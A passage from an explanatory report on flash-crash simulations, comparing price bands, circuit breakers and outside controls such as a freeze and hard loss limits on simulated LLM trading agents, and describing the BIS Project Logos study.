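That earlier model comes from *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014). It has 10,000 slow traders, who trade every 10 to 40 minutes, and 100 fast ones. Each fast trader stays out of the market until the price moves by more than that trader's own threshold, then buys or sells with equal probability. Over 1,200 simulated minutes, the market had an average of 8.8 flash crashes, defined as falls of at least 5 percent that reversed within 30 minutes.

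During the crashes, nearly all the fast traders' orders were to sell, even though each trader in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. This happened because few fast traders are active while prices are calm. If four are active, the chance that all of them sell is one in 16, but with 20 it is about one in a million. A crash then activates many more fast traders, whose orders split about evenly between buying and selling, and this helps the price recover. Because these traders act alike by accident, we can learn little from the model about agents that share a signal.

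It is more useful for judging minimum resting times. Jacob Leal and colleagues varied how long the fast traders' orders stayed in the book.

| Life of a fast trader's order | Flash crashes per run | Average length of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.8 | 14.1 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3.1 | 17.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2.1 | 20.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 1.7 | 19.0 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1.0 | 24.0 minutes |

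Longer-lasting orders made crashes rarer but recoveries slower, because old orders near the low price kept producing trades there. The first effect was much larger, so the time the market spent in crashes fell from about 124 minutes when orders lasted one minute to 24 minutes when they lasted 20 minutes. However, these orders lasted thousands of times longer than the few milliseconds that currency platforms have required.

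### Price bands against circuit breakers

Mizuta and Yagi simulated 1,000 traders in one share with a true value of 10,000 points. For part of each run, a fault turned 15 percent of orders into sales at whatever price buyers offered, and traders who had lost money added more sales. With limits too loose to have any effect, the price fell by about 2,054 points.

The researchers then compared a price band with a circuit breaker. Both rules measured the price against its level a set number of steps earlier, and both allowed a move of the same size. These are the average falls when the permitted move was 100 points:

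| Length of the window, in steps | Fall with a price band | Fall with a circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 2,000 | 1,296 | 869 |
| 5,000 | 612 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 315 | 315 |
| 20,000 | 209 | 208 |

Unfilled orders expired after 10,000 steps. The two rules worked equally well when the window was at least that long, but the band did worse when the window was shorter. Sell orders pile up at the band's lower edge, and if the band moves down before they expire, it leaves them behind at higher prices. Buyers then have to fill these orders before the price can rise.

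To test whether the wall of orders at the band's edge explained the difference between the rules, Mizuta and Yagi cancelled orders outside the band instead of moving them to its edge. With a permitted move of 20 points and a window of 2,000 steps, the difference shrank from 95 points to 3. With a permitted move of 100 points, it shrank from 427 to 247, so the wall explains only part of the difference there.

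American price bands use a five-minute window, and many limit orders wait longer than that, so a wall of limit orders could form in practice. A reopening auction after a pause should help clear it.

The circuit breaker also has an advantage in this model that it would not have against LLM agents. The fault ends at a fixed time whether or not the market is open, so a halt prevents some of the faulty selling. An agent that has read a bad headline will still try to sell when trading resumes. Mizuta and Yagi limit their preference for circuit breakers to mistaken orders in single shares, and the traders in their model never rush to sell before a halt.

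### What 15 published designs lack

Wang and Saxena built a simulation around LLM agents after reviewing how researchers design them. They narrowed 127 papers to 15 designs and rated how well each could foresee a crash, react quickly, limit its losses and recover. Of the 60 ratings, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the LLM to respond.

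Seven of the designs have published code, and none of that code enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. The paper on one design, QuantAgent, describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither.

The ratings are rough, since a paper may leave out a control that the system has. Ratings based on the paper and on the code agreed in only 39 of 63 cases across the seven designs and the review's nine measures, which also cover security. The published code also can't place orders with a broker, whose own checks would apply to any real account.

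### Putting LLM decisions into a market

The simulation uses the three models from the earlier discussion of headlines: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wang and Saxena showed each model 108 market situations, three times each. The situations combined one of nine recent price changes, from a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise, with a headline or none, a new or losing position, and one of three companies. Pooling the answers across companies gives nine answers from each model for each of 36 situations.

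The simulated agents then bought or sold with the measured probabilities. DeepSeek, for example, had chosen to sell a losing position in eight of nine answers after a 6 percent fall, so a DeepSeek agent in that situation sold with a probability of 89 percent. Each agent held 300 shares and, when it sold, sold them all in one order. Each decided once every 240 seconds, and the agents' decision times were staggered.

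The simulated traders trade one stock, worth $100 a share, for one hour. This market uses a formula that lowers the price when sell orders exceed buy orders, whereas Lopez-Lira's simulated market has a full order book. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, so if others sell a steady *R* shares a second, the price stops falling at *R*/80 dollars below $100.

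| Selling | Shares a second | *R*/80 | Average deepest fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| A program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents sell after a false headline | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The third row assumes that 14 in 15 agents receive the headline, as in the simulation. The formula predicts the first two falls almost exactly but underestimates the third, probably because programs sell steadily, while the agents' large orders sometimes arrive close together. In the simulation, an order also moves the price up to five times as much when the market is volatile.

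### How many agents does a crash take?

Wang and Saxena ran most settings 50 times, with up to 800 agents, and counted any price fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash. The false headline alone lowered the price by only 0.1 percent. The next table shows what DeepSeek agents added after the headline and during a crash started by the 220,000-share sale, which the researchers chose to match the size of the 2010 crash.

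| DeepSeek agents | Runs in which the headline caused a flash crash | Average deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

With 100 agents, the headline caused a crash in 2 percent of runs. With 300 or more, it caused one in every run for all three models.

When there was no headline, the choice of model mattered much more. Luna's agents, which ignored price changes, left the 2010-sized crash unchanged. Gemini's agents sometimes sold when they were losing money, and 400 of them deepened the fall to 10.8 percent.

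Nine answers per situation is a small sample. When the researchers redrew the answers at random, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the 2010-sized crash to between 15.8 and 18.1 percent, so that result is fairly reliable. The results for 800 Gemini agents during the smaller, 120,000-share sale are unreliable, because the proportion of runs with a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

### Why the American pause never started

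Wang and Saxena also added a version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the American rule for individual stocks. With 200 or 400 agents, the headline did not trigger a trading pause in any of 300 runs. The agents sell over four minutes, and the price band follows the average price of the last five minutes, so the band moves down with the price.

Suppose the price falls by $3 a minute for two minutes and then stays at $94.

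| Minutes since selling began | Price | Five-minute average | Lower edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $97.00 | $99.70 | $94.72 |
| 2 | $94.00 | $98.80 | $93.86 |
| 3 | $94.00 | $97.60 | $92.72 |
| 4 | $94.00 | $96.40 | $91.58 |

The price never reaches the band's lower edge. In the simulation, it fluctuated more and fell further, but it never stayed at the edge for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the band reduced the fall only from 9.6 to 8.2 percent.

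The real American rule might have done better. Wang and Saxena describe a band that follows the average continuously, but the real reference price changes only after the average has moved by at least 1 percent. In the example, the average is still $99.17 when the price reaches $95 after 100 seconds, so the real reference price would still be $100. The share would then enter a limit state at $95, which stops the band from moving and leads to a pause unless the sell orders clear in time. The result of 0 in 300 is therefore good evidence that a moving average can miss this kind of selling, but weaker evidence of how often the American rule would miss it.

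In the simulated crash the size of 2010's, the rule paused trading twice per run on average, and the price fell 12.9 percent instead of 17.3. The pauses only held the agents' orders back for five minutes and could not attract new buyers, as real pauses can.

### A freeze and loss limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls on the agents themselves. A freeze blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop the agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. Neither control needs a response from the LLM. The third control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

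The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | 120,000-share sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Confirmation by a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

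Confirmation works only against false news, because in the other two cases the agents respond to the price. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs. Hard limits are weaker against the headline because the first agents sell before they have lost anything.

Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit, which stops an agent from trading, with a stop-loss that sells the agent's shares at the same 3 percent threshold. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, as in the earlier example of ten firms. Adding the freeze did not prevent this in the 2010-sized crash, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

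#### A very sensitive trigger

The freeze starts when the price falls by three times its typical one-minute move in a calm market. Based on the simulation's figures for noise and value traders, that is roughly 15 to 25 cents on a $100 share. The price band allows a fall of 5 percent, or $5, which is at least 20 times as much, so the freeze succeeds partly because its trigger is much tighter.

This sensitivity also causes false alarms. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per freeze, the Gemini agents would be frozen for about 24 minutes of every calm hour. Raising the threshold to five typical moves reduced the false alarms to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With both the higher threshold and the hard limits in place, every fall stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

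An exchange could hardly halt all trading every time the price fell 20 cents. A broker could freeze its customers' agents that often with much less disruption, because everyone else would keep trading. But the freeze looks so effective in the simulation because there it mostly removes sellers and leaves all the value traders in place. If agents also placed many of the market's buy orders, the freeze would have the same drawback as a market-wide AI switch.

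The freeze and hard limits did not trap investors after true news. When the share's real value fell by 8 percent, 400 uncontrolled agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1 percent of it. But the value traders in this test knew the new value and traded towards it. In a real market, some of the frozen agents might be among the first to understand the news.

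### Testing the assumptions

Wang and Saxena repeated the experiment in 15 settings, mostly with DeepSeek agents. The table gives a selection.

| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Fall from the large sale, no agents | Fall from the large sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
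| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

In all 15 settings, the freeze and hard limits together kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. The number of agents needed for a crash is much less certain, since results for 200 agents range from 0 to 100 percent.

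#### Timing and order size

Faster agents made the large sale much worse because they sold while the price was still falling. Giving each agent its own decision cycle eased the headline crash, although 600 such agents still crashed the market in 97 percent of runs. Real agents probably vary more than these. If all 400 decided only once an hour, they would sell about 31 shares per second after the headline, which the value traders would absorb at a discount of about 40 cents.

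Selling everything in one order also contributes to crashes. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never crashed the market, but 400 still crashed it every time. Smaller orders prevent the sudden bunching of sales but don't reduce the total amount sold.

Each agent also has a large holding, $30,000 of a single stock, so 400 of them can sell $12 million. Wang and Saxena estimate that it would take 1,500 agents to crash a market five times as deep, about 1 percent of the AI-traded accounts that Robinhood reported. If each account held $2,000 of the stock instead, it would take 22,500 accounts, or 15 percent, to sell as much as those 1,500 agents.

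#### Variety among the agents

Mixing the models hardly helped against the headline because all three sold in response to it. It helped more in the large sale, where Luna's agents did not join the selling.

Prompts describing different types of investor, such as a retiree or a day trader, made the agents less alike but also made a crash worse. Luna had ignored price falls, but it sold during them when told to act as a momentum trader. With five types of investor, 400 Luna agents deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2 to 12.7 percent. Variety therefore helps only if some of the new traders hold their shares or buy when the others sell.

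#### Who is left to buy

The value traders always know what the share is worth, never run out of money and, unlike many buyers in May 2010, never leave the market. The simulation partly allows for a loss of buyers by making orders move the price more in a volatile market, but it still always has buyers at every price below $100. So it could understate how far a real price would fall. It may also understate the benefit of a long halt, because no new bargain hunters can arrive during one.

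#### Agents that do not know the rule

The agents have no information about the freeze, so none tries to sell ahead of it. Wang and Saxena tested whether live models would behave like the table of measured probabilities, using 10,003 separate decisions by Luna during simulated crashes. The results matched, with crashes in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400. But Luna's prompts did not mention the freeze either.

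Agents that knew about the freeze would have little chance to sell early, because a single 300-share order lowers the price by 12 cents even in a calm market. Their owners could more easily escape the freeze by moving to a broker that doesn't use one. If half of 400 DeepSeek agents were moved, those 200 unfrozen agents would be enough to crash the market in most runs. The freeze therefore has to cover nearly all the agents trading a share, which is difficult for brokers to arrange individually.

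### Project Logos

Central banks are building a simulation of their own. In April 2026, the Bank of England told lawmakers that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On 4 June, BIS launched Project Logos with the Bank and Germany's Bundesbank.

Project Logos will compare LLM agents with simulated managers that follow fixed rules. Both will manage portfolios under controlled conditions, dividing money among investments. The researchers will study what makes LLM agents act alike, how they interpret information and how they respond to constraints. According to a BIS project poster, the project also aims to study how agents amplify stress and to explore interventions that change their behaviour, both of which are especially relevant to trading controls.

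The BIS project could fill an important gap, because Wang and Saxena simulated only one share. Simulating managers who hold many investments could reproduce something like the quantitative funds' losses of August 2007. But BIS describes a study of how managers allocate money, which may be too slow-moving to test a pause of seconds or minutes. BIS has not said whether the interventions will include trading halts. It plans to publish a proof of concept and a report but has released no results yet.
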